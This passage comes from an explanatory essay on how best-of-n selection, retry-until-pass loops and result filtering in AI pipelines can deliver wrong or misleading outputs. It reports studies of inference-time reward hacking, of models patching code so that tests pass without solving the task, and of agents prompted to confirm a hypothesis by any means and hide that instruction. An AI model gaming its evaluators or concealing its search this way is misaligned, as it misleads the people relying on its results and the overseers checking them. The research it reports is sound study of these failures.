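That dependence between error and quality is probably the more realistic danger. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores that two openly available reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. Most of the distributions looked close to a bell curve, and the one ambiguous case came from random strings of text. Yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton had reported in 2022 that quality falls when developers optimise too hard against small reward models. Kwa and colleagues suggest that a link between error and quality explains this. They also show that an evaluator can be right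 on average at every level of quality and still fail. If its scores are exact for very good and very bad candidates but noisy for middling ones, the highest scores all go to middling candidates.

### The point where more selection hurts

Whether a larger n helps can be read from a single curve. Rank all the candidates a model might produce by score, and plot the average true quality at each percentile. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, call this the calibration curve. If Q(u) is its height at percentile u, with u running from 0 to 1, the average quality of the best of n is

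∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

The factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ is the weight that best-of-n puts on each percentile. With one candidate, every percentile counts equally, and as n grows, the weight moves to the top. The top 1 per cent of scores produces about 5 per cent of winners when n is 5, about half when n is 64, and over 99 per cent when n is 500. A defect confined to that top 1 per cent would barely affect the evaluator's average accuracy but would determine almost every result of a pipeline that drew 500 candidates.

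Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, used the same formula to explain why the quality of the selected output can rise and then fall as n grows. They assume that the candidates are independent draws from one model, that no two have the same score, and that true quality has an upper limit and changes smoothly with the score. The rise and fall occurs when true quality increases with score at the lowest scores and decreases with score at the highest. A larger n at first mostly avoids bad candidates, but later it mostly chooses among candidates near the top, where a higher score means lower quality. Khalaf and colleagues call the turning point the hacking threshold. They also list three other patterns, in which quality improves throughout, declines from the start, or falls and then recovers.

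They also state that quality can change direction at most once as n grows, which is too strong. Gui and colleagues proved a looser limit, that quality changes direction no more often than the calibration curve does, and it can do so twice. For example, the curve Q(u) = u − u²⁰ + 5u¹⁰⁰⁰ meets all the assumptions and slopes upwards at both ends, so by the original classification more candidates should always help. But the winner's average quality rises from 0.46 with one candidate to 0.66 with five, drops to 0.50 with about 40, and climbs to 2.5 with 1,000. A developer who increases n until quality first falls will therefore find the best setting only if the curve has a single peak.

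The quality of the top-scoring output depends on how the scoring errors are distributed. Gui and colleagues distinguish three cases, assuming that quality has an upper limit and the errors are independent of quality. With bell-curve errors, the quality of the selected output approaches its maximum as n grows, although very slowly. With exponential tails, such as those of the Laplace distribution, it levels off somewhere between the average and the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the average. A good correlation between score and quality can delay that return to a larger n but doesn't prevent it.

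Accuracy can fall steeply when a reward model chooses from a larger number of answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, drew up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, and selected the one that a reward model scored highest. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent with 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3 per cent to 1.7 per cent.

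Such declines are not typical. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 candidates for each question. The highest-scoring candidates were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of which involved writing short Python programs. For three of the reward models, choosing a program at random worked best, and choosing the highest-scoring of 32 lowered the share of correct programs by between 8 and 17 percentage points. One of the three was Nemotron-340B, so a large evaluator is not necessarily safe.

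In a separate test with 256 answers to each mathematics problem, Gui and colleagues found no clear decline for any reward model that received both the question and the answer. This result is reassuring only up to n = 256, because they also proved that no test on a finite pool can rule out a decline at some larger n. A defect rare enough to be missing from the pool could still dominate a larger one.

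### Is this only error?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that it has anything to do with deception. On this view, evaluators make random mistakes that let some bad answers through, but this does not bias the pipeline towards misleading people. *UniScale* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It analysed 105,840 scored answers from one verifier and found that a correct answer outscored a wrong one about 81 per cent of the time. The scores of wrong answers looked randomly scattered rather than consistently too high.

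Picking the highest-scoring output can mislead recipients who rely on the score. Even when the evaluator is unbiased and errors average out across the pool, picking the maximum favours candidates whose scores are too high. An estimated sales increase, predicted saving or confidence rating chosen for being the highest will therefore be too high on average, and most recipients who rely on such figures will err in the same direction.

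The sceptic has a stronger case about the content of the answers, because random errors never make selection worse than a random draw. But random variation in scores is harmless only if it is the same for sound and misleading candidates. Suppose the scores of sound candidates follow a bell curve with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of misleading candidates average 0 but have a standard deviation of 2, since some are obvious failures and others are more polished than any honest answer would be. As before, one candidate in ten is misleading.

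| Pass mark | Sound candidates that pass (t) | Misleading candidates that pass (f) | Misleading share of accepted candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 50% | 6% |
| 2 | 16% | 16% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 65% |

With the same evaluator, a lenient filter reduces the share of misleading outputs, but a strict one greatly increases it. At a pass mark of 2, misleading and non-misleading outputs pass at the same rate, so filtering doesn't change the share. Best-of-n follows the same pattern as the number of candidates grows. The winner is misleading about 7 per cent of the time with three candidates, 11 per cent with ten, 35 per cent with 100 and 80 per cent with 1,000.

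Gui and colleagues proved the general version, in which errors follow a bell curve but vary most for the worst candidates. As n grows, the selected candidate ends up worse than one drawn at random. In simulations of this kind, one evaluator had a ranking accuracy of 83 per cent even though its selections got worse as n grew. Selection favours whichever kind of answer is more common at the very top of the scale than in the pool, so the finding in *UniScale* that wrong answers scatter widely doesn't by itself show which kind that is.

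An evaluator that favours wrong answers misleads people in a consistent direction only if it responds to a feature that goes with the same kind of false belief on many questions. The feature must also help misleading candidates more than sound ones, either because more misleading candidates have it or because they have it in more extreme forms. If a judge instead favours an irrelevant detail that appears in different wrong answers on different questions, one recipient will believe a number is too high and another that it is too low.

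Filtering for definite results favours misleading outputs when there is often nothing to find. If a hundred companies each ran the checkout pipeline on a useless redesign, about half of the reports with a definite result would show a rise in sales and half a fall. The average of these reports would be close to the truth about sales, but each one would give a manager the false impression that the redesign had made a difference.

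## What does retrying until something passes do?

A pipeline that retries until a candidate passes makes more attempts at hard tasks than at easy ones. Each extra attempt may produce a right answer, but it may also produce a wrong one that the evaluator accepts.

### One task

Suppose a pipeline sends the same prompt again after each rejection and gives the model no hint of what went wrong. On each attempt, let a be the chance that the model produces a right answer and the evaluator accepts it, and b the chance that the model produces a wrong answer and the evaluator accepts it. The chance that the evaluator accepts anything is s = a + b. A wrong answer gets through on the third attempt if the evaluator rejects two candidates and then accepts a wrong one, which has probability (1 − s)²b. Adding up the probabilities for every attempt up to a limit of K gives

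chance of delivering a wrong answer = (b/s)(1 − (1 − s)^K)

The first factor, b/s, is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. As with a filter, this share doesn't depend on K. The second factor is the chance that the evaluator accepts something within K attempts, and it rises towards 1 as K grows.

Suppose a model gets a hard task right on 1 per cent of attempts, and an evaluator passes 90 per cent of right answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones. With a single attempt, the pipeline delivers a right answer 1 per cent of the time, a wrong one 5 per cent, and nothing 94 per cent. With up to 50 attempts, it delivers a right answer 15 per cent of the time, a wrong one 80 per cent, and nothing 5 per cent. About 85 per cent of the delivered answers are wrong in both cases, but with retries the pipeline delivers a wrong answer that passed the evaluator in most of the cases where a single attempt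 would have delivered nothing.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives the same error share and shows that, with no limit on retries, the average number of attempts is 1/s, or about 17 for the hard task. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that making accepted answers more reliable takes a different way of generating or checking them. If the evaluator is a proof checker, b is zero and retrying can only help.

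Retrying also differs from a vote among judges. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that checking the same answer several times independently can make the evaluator more reliable, while drawing a new answer each time only continues the search.

Many pipelines work in steps and retry each step until it passes. Suppose the evaluator rejects a share ρ of attempts at every step, and a share α of the answers it accepts are wrong. Liu and colleagues show that N steps, with at most R attempts at each, all come out right with probability

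((1 − ρ^R)(1 − α))^N

In a 20-step pipeline where half of all attempts are rejected and 2 per cent of accepted answers are wrong, the chance of finishing with every answer right is 5 per cent with a limit of three attempts per step and 66 per cent with a limit of twelve. The gain is large because, with only three attempts, the pipeline usually runs out of attempts at some step and stops. But the chance that it finishes with an undetected error also rises, from 2 to 33 per cent, if later steps neither detect nor correct earlier mistakes. For such a pipeline to be right 95 per cent of the time, no more than about 0.26 per cent of the answers accepted at each step can be wrong, however many retries it allows.

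### Easy tasks finish first

Retrying therefore doesn't change how reliable an accepted answer is on a single task, but it makes accepted answers less reliable across a mix of tasks. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 tasks are hard ones like the one above, and the other 500 are easy ones that the model gets right on 80 per cent of attempts. The evaluator is the same for both.

| Attempts allowed | Right answers delivered | Wrong answers delivered | No answer | Wrong share of delivered answers |
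|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 364 | 30 | 606 | 7.5% |
| 2 | 466 | 54 | 480 | 10% |
| 5 | 512 | 117 | 371 | 19% |
| 10 | 528 | 198 | 274 | 27% |
| 20 | 547 | 303 | 150 | 36% |
| 50 | 566 | 409 | 25 | 42% |

After one attempt, more than nine in ten accepted answers are for easy tasks, and only about 1 per cent of those are wrong. By the fifth attempt, the pipeline has finished almost all the easy tasks, so nearly every answer it accepts after that is for a hard task. Raising the limit from five attempts to 50 adds 54 right answers and 292 wrong ones.

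The damage depends on how unevenly difficulty is spread across tasks, which a developer will not discover by testing this pipeline with one attempt per task. The model is right on 40.5 per cent of attempts overall. If every task had exactly that success rate, the first row of the table would be the same, but the share of delivered answers that are wrong would stay at 7.5 per cent whatever the limit on attempts. With a limit of 50, the pipeline would deliver about 925 right answers and 75 wrong ones.

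Real tasks vary a great deal rather than dividing neatly into two kinds. Iyengar cites Schaeffer and colleagues, who attribute the slow, steady gains from repeated sampling to a heavy-tailed distribution of success rates across problems. In arithmetic tests by Liu and colleagues, models with similar accuracy on the first attempt differed widely in how many problems they could solve after repeated attempts. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's error rate varied sharply from one point to another in a long chain of calculations, even though the calculations all had the same form.

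An answer that took more attempts to pass is therefore more likely to be wrong. In the example, an answer that passes on the first attempt is wrong 7.5 per cent of the time. One that first passes on the third attempt is wrong 42 per cent of the time, and on the fifth, 78 per cent. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on selecting mathematical solutions for training, found this pattern in real data. It grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before any solution passed an automatic check, then had human experts and model judges re-examine solutions that had passed. The share of wrong solutions rose with the number of attempts, and the model judges underestimated it.

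### Programs that pass their tests

In 2024 Stroebl and colleagues used hidden tests to expose wrong programs that had passed the standard tests, and also calculated how many attempts are worth making. They drew 200 programs for each task in the HumanEval benchmark and replayed them in 1,000 random orders. A correct program scored 1 point. One that passed the standard tests but failed the hidden ones lost between 0 and 8 points, depending on how harmful they assumed a hidden bug to be. If no program passed, the score was 0.

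When a hidden bug was counted as four times as harmful as a correct program was useful, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison, even though extra attempts carried no penalty. When bugs were harmful enough, the best limit for some models was zero. The 1,000 tasks above follow the same pattern. If a wrong answer is as harmful as a right one is useful, the pipeline should stop after three attempts, because the fourth delivers more wrong answers than right ones.

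Stroebl and colleagues also attribute the decline to easy tasks finishing first. When they fitted a model of easy and hard tasks to Llama 3.1 8B, 58 per cent of the tasks were easy, with a success rate of 87 per cent, and the rest were hard, with a success rate of 13 per cent. The tests accepted a quarter of wrong programs. On those figures, the wrong share of accepted programs starts at 16 per cent and never exceeds 28 per cent. This rise is milder than the one in the table because the hard tasks are less hard. The rise also differed between models. It was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and only gradual for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not say why.

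Their results show a limit on how accurate a weak model can become by retrying. If a strong model's first attempts are correct more often than the weak model's passing programs are, no number of retries will make the weak model as accurate as the strong one.

The wrong programs that the researchers inspected look like honest mistakes. One task asked for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list, and a model wrote one that also rounded every number down to a whole number. It passed because the standard tests contained only whole numbers. The wrong programs that passed followed instructions about naming, commenting and line length less often than the correct ones did, so passing did not favour programs that merely looked good, and a careful reader might have had some warning.

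These experiments used models that are now old and human-written tests that rejected no correct programs. Fewer tasks are hard for stronger models, but their developers also give them harder tasks.

### Retries with feedback

The formula for a single task applies to *blind retries', in which the model never learns why the evaluator rejected its last answer. In a *retry with feedback*, the next prompt includes the verdict, an error message or the rejected answer. The chances a and b can then change from one attempt to the next, and the wrong share can rise or fall. If feedback doubles both chances, the pipeline finishes sooner but the wrong share stays the same. The wrong share falls only if feedback multiplies the chance of an accepted right answer by a larger factor than the chance of an accepted wrong one.

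Suppose a function calculates delivery charges from last year's rates, and a test reports that it charges £5.49 for a 2-kilogram parcel instead of £4.99. The model may correct all the rates, or it may add a rule for 2-kilogram parcels only. Both versions pass, and the model may add the rule because it sincerely misreads the error message as showing that these parcels have a special price. Over many rounds, feedback can also lead a model to weaknesses in the evaluator that it would not have found in a first draft.

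*Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (Rykhtik, 2026) compared the two kinds of retry. Two small models, Ornith 1.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B, attempted 72 tasks in Python, SQL (a database language) and shell scripting. Each program was accepted if it passed visible checks and counted as correct if it passed hidden tests. When the first answer failed the visible checks, the model got one more attempt, with either the original prompt alone ("redraw") or the prompt plus its rejected answer and the error report ("repair").

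Redrawing raised the number of correct final programs from 37 to 43 for Ornith and from 40 to 45 for Gemma. From the same baselines, repair raised it to 38 for Ornith and 46 for Gemma. The accepted programs break down as follows.

| Model | Wrong among accepted first answers | After one redraw | After one repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ornith | 17 of 54 (31%) | 20 of 63 (32%) | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Gemma | 9 of 49 (18%) | 10 of 55 (18%) | 10 of 56 (18%) |

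Five of the six repaired programs from Ornith that passed the visible checks were wrong, compared with three of the nine redrawn programs that passed. This difference is consistent with error reports helping Ornith satisfy the checks without solving the task, but the numbers are far too small to establish this. None of the differences in correct programs that Rykhtik tested was statistically significant, and Gemma's results show no such pattern. With only one retry, a large rise in the share of passing programs that were wrong was unlikely.

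At least for Ornith, the weakness of the visible checks mattered more than the kind of retry. For 16 of the 40 Python tasks, the prompt had no runnable examples, so the checks tested little more than whether the code loaded and had a function with the right name. They accepted all 16 of Ornith's first answers to these tasks, and nine were wrong. On tasks with runnable examples, four of Ornith's 19 accepted answers were wrong. Gemma's accepted answers were mostly right with or without examples.

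### Medical images and repeated mistakes

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with more rounds of feedback, tested six small models whose weights anyone can download on questions about medical images. Each model answered a question and then, in a fresh context, judged whether its answer was correct. The verdict and its explanation went into the prompt for the next answer. The researchers followed 6,000 questions, 200 for each combination of model and dataset, over five turns.

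Of the answers that were wrong at the start, 87.7 per cent were judged "correct" at least once while still wrong. Accuracy fell from 41.2 to 38.6 per cent. Retrying corrected between 1.5 and 5.9 per cent of the wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

Most false acceptances came from the first check, and later turns added only 9 to 15 percentage points. In the researchers' separate tests of single checks, the models accepted 71 per cent of wrong answers on average. If every check had an independent 71 per cent chance of accepting a wrong answer, 99.8 per cent of wrong answers would have been accepted within five turns. The real figure is lower because repeated checks of the same answer tend to give the same result.

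New attempts also tend to repeat old mistakes. In another experiment, Jin and colleagues took 1,503 wrong answers and asked the models to answer the same questions again without seeing their earlier answers. Only 125 of the new answers were right, and about three-quarters contained the same error or one compatible with it. A wrong first answer suggests that the question is hard for that model, so further attempts are much less likely to succeed than the model's average attempt. When judging answers, all six models were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high.

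Retrying can also replace right answers with wrong ones. The prompt for each new turn asked the model to "provide a corrected answer", which may have led it to change some correct ones. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) measured this loss in a different setting, in which a detector flagged suspicious answers and the pipeline replaced each with a new attempt. The detector was quite accurate, since 473 of the 540 answers it flagged were wrong. But the new attempts corrected only 58 of those and lost 50 of the 67 right ones, a net gain of eight answers. With a perfect detector, the same number of flags and the same rate of repair, the gain would have been about 66.

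In the medical loop, Jin and colleagues replaced the plain "is this correct?" check with a three-stage one. The model names a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival, looks for that detail without seeing either answer, and then decides which answer the observation supports. This cut the share of wrong answers that ever received a false acceptance from 87.7 to 42.7 per cent, though for one of the six models, MedGemma, false acceptances rose on three of the five datasets. Final accuracy was 41.3 per cent, almost the same as before the retries, so the new check stopped the loop from doing harm but did not make it useful. It also needed about nine requests per question.

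### Errors accepted before the first retry

A pipeline that stops at the first answer that passes never returns to an answer it has accepted. If the evaluator accepts a share α of failed first attempts, even perfect retries can fix at most a share 1 − α of those failures. Xu (2026), in *Don't Read the Log*, built an experiment in which this limit explains the whole result.

The pipeline makes short videos. A planner decides what to do, a video model generates a clip and a judge model compares it with the request. Each request named two events, such as picking up a mug and then drinking from it. Xu started from 36 clips in which the second event was missing. If the judge rejected a clip, the planner had up to four rounds to fix it, and could generate a new clip, add narration or run an extra check. Regenerated clips contained the missing event 85 per cent of the time.

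The judge, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, saw frames from the clip and a log of the work so far. The log contained the request, the plan with both events, and the video model's final status, "success". Every line of the log was true, but the status meant only that the software had returned a clip, whether or not anyone in it drank from the mug.

The judge ended up passing all 36 clips, but only 28 per cent of them were good. One of the planners was a language model, free to choose any of the three actions. It could have gamed the judge by adding narration, which took almost no resources and changed no frames, but it chose to generate a new clip in all 13 of its decisions. Every clip that the judge sent back ended up showing the event, but the judge had accepted 72 per cent of the failed clips before the planner did anything.

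When Xu gave the judge only the frames, it accepted 14 per cent of the failed clips at the start, and 86 per cent of the final clips were good. The average number of new clips per request rose from 0.36 to 1.11, because the pipeline now replaced failed clips that the judge had previously accepted. A larger judge, with 32 billion parameters, was less influenced by the log and accepted 25 per cent of the failed clips. When the log also included the smaller judge's verdict, the larger judge accepted 69 per cent. Using two evaluators in a row gave little protection because the second relied on the first one's verdict.

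Every clip in the experiment began as a failure, so the 28 per cent figure does not measure the quality of a typical video pipeline. If 15 per cent of first clips failed instead, and the judge missed 72 per cent of those failures, about 11 per cent of delivered clips would be bad. The loop was also simulated, using clips Xu had already generated and labelled. The problem may also be confined to weaker judges. In a separate test on single clips, a false log of the event raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's acceptance of failed clips from 19 to 90 per cent, but raised GPT-5.4-mini's only from 12 to 14 per cent. Claude Opus 5's rate, measured on fewer clips, did not change.

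The same kind of limit applies to Rykhtik's programs. The visible checks accepted 17 wrong first answers from Ornith, so even if every retry had succeeded, at most 55 of its 72 final programs could have been correct. For Gemma the limit was 63. Allowing more retries would not fix the wrong answers that the checks accepted, because the pipeline never retries those tasks.

### What a pass leads the recipient to believe

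Retrying with a decent evaluator produces fewer wrong answers than using no selection. If the pipeline with 1,000 tasks delivered the model's first answer every time, 595 answers would be wrong. With 50 attempts and a check, it delivers 409 wrong answers and 566 right ones. Selection therefore does not make this pipeline deliver more falsehoods than a random draw would.

Retrying can still mislead people about how far to trust an answer. Suppose a manager has used the pipeline for months with a limit of one attempt, and has learned that about one delivered answer in 13 is wrong. A programmer then raises the limit to 50. The manager sees far fewer blanks and the same "passed" label, and has good reason to think the system has improved. But more than two in five of the delivered answers are now wrong. The model and the evaluator are as good as before, and no call has tried to deceive anyone.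 The label is now weaker evidence that an answer is right, and the manager isn't shown the attempt count, which would have revealed the change.

These experiments don't show whether real recipients make this mistake. Stroebl and colleagues counted programs that failed hidden tests, as did Rykhtik. Jin and colleagues compared answers with reference answers, and Xu compared the judge's verdicts with labels for the clips. None of them asked people what they believed after reading the result. A programmer who treats passing the tests as a first check, and reviews the code anyway, may lose only time. Xu's experiment comes closest to measuring a false impression, because an operator who watched only the judge's verdicts would have seen a success rate of 100 per cent.

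## Can a pipeline mislead when every output is true?

The retry pipelines misled people by delivering wrong answers under a label that had become less reliable. A pipeline can also mislead people with right answers, because the weight a true result deserves depends on how many attempts it took to find it.

### The missing number in the checkout report

The 5 per cent significance level in the manager's report describes one analysis chosen in advance, but the checkout pipeline ran twenty. If the new page has no effect and the twenty were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

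1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

A useless page would therefore produce a "significant" report 64 per cent of the time.

But these analyses share their data, so a lucky week for the new page can cause false alarms in several at once. The table gives the chance of at least one false alarm in twenty analyses, assuming the test results follow bell curves and every pair has the same correlation.

| Correlation between analyses | Chance of at least one false alarm |
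|---|---|
| 0 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 42% |
| 0.8 | 22% |
| 1 | 5% |

The manager would need to know how many analyses the pipeline ran and how similar they were. With only the number of analyses, the manager could still make a cautious correction by dividing the threshold by that number. If each of twenty analyses has to meet a threshold of 0.25 per cent, the chance of any false alarm is at most 5 per cent, however correlated the analyses are.

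Suppose 20 redesigns in every 100 really change sales, and a single analysis detects a real change 80 per cent of the time. A pipeline that runs one analysis per redesign will report 16 real changes and 4 false alarms, so 80 per cent of its significant reports will be right. A pipeline that runs twenty independent analyses per redesign will report all 20 real changes but also about 51 false alarms, so only 28 per cent of its significant reports will be right. The wider search has some value because it finds four more real changes, but a report from one pipeline could be word for word the same as a report from the other.

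### What a sceptical buyer infers from silence

A careful manager might assume the worst about anything a report leaves out. Economists have worked out when this defence succeeds by studying *persuasion games*. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) defines these as games in which sellers give buyers verifiable information to influence what the buyers do.

The basic result appears in Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), which describes a salesman who knows several facts about a product and earns more when the buyer buys more. He may withhold any fact, but he can't lie, perhaps because the buyer can check what he says. Suppose the only fact is a quality grade from 1 to 5. A salesman with a 5 will show it. A buyer who sees no grade then knows that it is at most 4, so a salesman with a 4 does better by showing it too. The same reasoning applies to 3 and then to 2, so only a salesman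 with a 1 has nothing to gain from showing his grade. The buyer can therefore infer from silence that the grade is 1, and withholding it doesn't mislead him.

Milgrom's proof is more general. A salesman can always disclose everything, so he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than the full facts would. The buyer's estimates are therefore never too low, and since a rational buyer's estimates are right on average, they can't be too high either.

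Milgrom also considered a buyer with time for only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, but this selection doesn't fool the buyer, who knows how many facts there are and assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Similarly, a manager who knew that the checkout pipeline had run twenty analyses and delivered the clearest could assume that the other nineteen were no clearer.

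### Why the inference fails when the count is unknown

In both versions of the game, the buyer knows how much the salesman could have shown. Milgrom noted that in his basic model, the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested making the number of facts random and unverifiable, but left that model to others.

Suppose product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and half of all sellers have tested their product. Sellers with a test result can show it, but those without one cannot prove they have none. Buyers can no longer treat silence as proof of the worst, because many silent sellers have nothing to show. In equilibrium, sellers with results below about 41 stay silent, and buyers value a silent seller's product at about 41. That value is right on average for silent sellers as a group, but buyers overrate the products whose test results were withheld,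 which average about 21, and underrate the untested ones, which average 50.

An undisclosed attempt count has the same effect. Suppose half of all pipelines run one analysis and the other half run twenty independent ones. About 93 per cent of false alarms will come from the second half. A manager who knows these proportions can discount every report equally, which is too harsh on the pipelines that ran one analysis and too lenient on the others. Only a manager who doesn't know that any pipeline runs twenty analyses will be misled on average, because that manager won't discount the reports at all.

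Secrecy about the search does not always help the sender. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) models a sender who learns in secret and has a limited ability to misreport what she finds. In equilibrium, the receiver is as sceptical as possible about her claims and still learns everything she discovered. In the tested-products example, who has a result to hide is a matter of chance, but Escudé's sender can influence what she learns. The receiver therefore has to allow for the possibility that she has secretly made her message less meaningful.

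These results assume that readers reason correctly about the sender's incentives. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, some participants played researchers who could manipulate a sample, and others played evaluators who judged the result. The researchers behaved as the theory predicted, but the evaluators departed from it significantly.

A pipeline may also arouse less suspicion than a salesman. The buyer knows that the salesman wants to sell, and so can guess which facts he would hide. The checkout pipeline has no stake in the new page. The manager would have to know that its filter drops inconclusive analyses to draw the right inference from what the pipeline leaves out.

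### When selection helps the reader

A reader who does know how the selection works can sometimes learn more from a selected result than from a random one. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares an evaluator who sees a single random result with one who sees the highest of k results and knows k. Each result is the true effect plus a random error, and the evaluator must decide, for example, whether to approve a treatment.

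The effect of known selection depends on how the errors are distributed. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is at most x. A larger k makes the reported result more informative if log(−log F(x)) is a concave function of x, as it is for bell-curve errors. It makes the result less informative if the function is convex, as it is for exponential errors, which have a thicker upper tail. For errors that follow the Gumbel distribution, the function is linear and known selection makes no difference.

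Selection raises the reported result, but evaluators can subtract the average shift if they know k. The remaining error depends on how much the highest result varies. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of twenty results is on average 1.87 too high, but its standard deviation is only 0.53. After the correction, it is almost twice as precise as a single random result. With exponential errors, the standard deviation is 1 for a single result and 1.26 for the highest of twenty, so selection leaves evaluators worse off even after the correction.

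The next table applies this to decisions about redesigns. We assume that half of the redesigns are useful, that a useful one raises the result by two standard errors, that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

| What the evaluator sees | Useless changes accepted | Useful changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One random result | 16% | 16% |
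| Highest of 2, mistaken for a random result | 29% | 3% |
| Highest of 20, mistaken for a random result | 97% | 0% |
| Highest of 20, with the count known | 4% | 2% |

The last two evaluators see the same result. The one who knows how many attempts were made makes better decisions than an evaluator who sees a random result, while the one who doesn't know accepts nearly everything.

Seeing all twenty results would be better still, but the evaluator may not have time for them, or the researcher might not produce them. An earlier version of the paper, by Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018), gives an example where a researcher will run a study if he is allowed to report the better of two results, but not if he must report everything.

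The 2018 version also considers evaluators who don't know k. If k is equally likely to be one or two and the errors follow a bell curve, an evaluator who allows for this often still does better than with a random result, though not as well as with a known k. With Gumbel errors, uncertainty about k always does harm. If an evaluator doesn't suspect selection, is undecided beforehand, and the errors are symmetrical, seeing the higher of two results does no harm on balance, because fewer false rejections offset the extra false acceptances (second row of the table). If she was already strongly inclined to reject, unnoticed selection can improve her decisions. But if she is undecided and sees the highest of twenty results, the harm is severe.

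When the results come from a single dataset, they share some of their error, and selection can't remove the shared part. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the highest of twenty results is on average 1.32 standard errors too high, with a standard deviation of 0.80 standard errors. Selection is less dangerous to a reader who doesn't know about it, and less useful to one who does, than it would be if the errors were independent.

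### Five thousand AI analysts

Selecting among sound analyses of the same data can mislead in practice only if those analyses differ enough for the choice to matter. Human analysts do reach different conclusions. When 29 teams used the same data to examine whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin, 20 found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) repeated this kind of study with 4,946 runs of AI agents. They used the referee data, data from a randomised trial of whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, and US election surveys. The agents used the surveys to test whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their ideology more closely. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. It worked alone for up to an hour, choosing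 how to clean the data, what to adjust for and which statistical model to use. It then had to report an estimate and say whether the hypothesis was supported.

The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. A separate copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 audited the whole transcript of each run and rejected runs that had, for example, invented results or estimated the wrong quantity. About two-thirds of the runs, 3,303 in all, passed.

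The conclusions of these audited runs still differed. On the election surveys, even the direction of the effect varied between runs. The differences came from ordinary choices, such as how many variables to adjust for, how to calculate standard errors and whether to combine survey years.

The researchers also varied the prompt.

| Prompt | What it told the agent | Runs rejected by the audit |
|---|---|---|
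| Standard | Be rigorous and transparent | 23% |
| Negative | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Positive | You are already convinced that it is true | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search exhaustively for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Strong confirmation-seeking | The same, but achieve it by any means and hide the instruction | 57% |

Runs given the strong confirmation-seeking prompt declared the hypothesis supported more often than runs given the negative prompt, by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 on the programming trial. The audit narrowed the gap but did not close it. Results differed much less between the positive and negative prompts, which only expressed an expectation.

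The audit is not independent, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged its own runs as well as those by Claude Haiku 4.5. It rejected 5 per cent of its own runs under the standard prompt, but 29 per cent of Haiku's. Sonnet's analyses may have been better, but Lu, Teehan and colleagues found that checking helps least when a model judges its own answers, so some of Sonnet's bad runs may have passed.

Some questions leave less room for disagreement. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the referee study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original figure, so selecting among those runs could have changed a pipeline's reported estimate only a little.

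### Exploration and selection

Bertran and colleagues compared finished reports, while Miao and colleagues also recorded how each agent arrived at its report. Their study covered four disputed questions, which concerned coffee and health, immigration and support for the welfare state, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. For each question, 20 agents held one belief and 20 held the opposing one. In each of ten rounds, an agent fitted ten *specifications* (complete sets of choices about data, measures and method) and could see the results of all earlier rounds. After the last round, it picked one of its 100 specifications to report.

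On immigration, both sides estimated how much welfare support changes with each extra percentage point of immigrants, and their estimates differed on average by 2.0 percentage points. Human researchers with opposing views had differed by 2.8 points on the same data. Shuffling the immigration figures among countries and years destroyed any real relationship with welfare support, but the two sides still differed by 0.8 points.

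Because the agents logged every specification, Miao and colleagues could split the gap into two parts. The *exploration effect* is the change in the average gap from round 1 to round 10. The *selection effect* is the further change from the round 10 average to the gap in the specifications the agents chose to report. Both effects contributed substantially. On all four questions, the gap was close to zero in round 1, grew over the rounds and widened again at the final choice.

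The logs also show how exploration led the two sides to different estimates. Specifications that measured immigration as the foreign-born share of the population tended to give negative estimates, while those that used the yearly flow of migrants tended to give positive ones. Agents with pro-immigration views had about twice the odds of using flows as the others. In one case, two agents got almost the same slightly negative result from a simple regression and responded differently, though an expert could defend either response. The anti-immigration agent treated the result as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting it and decided to adjust for them.

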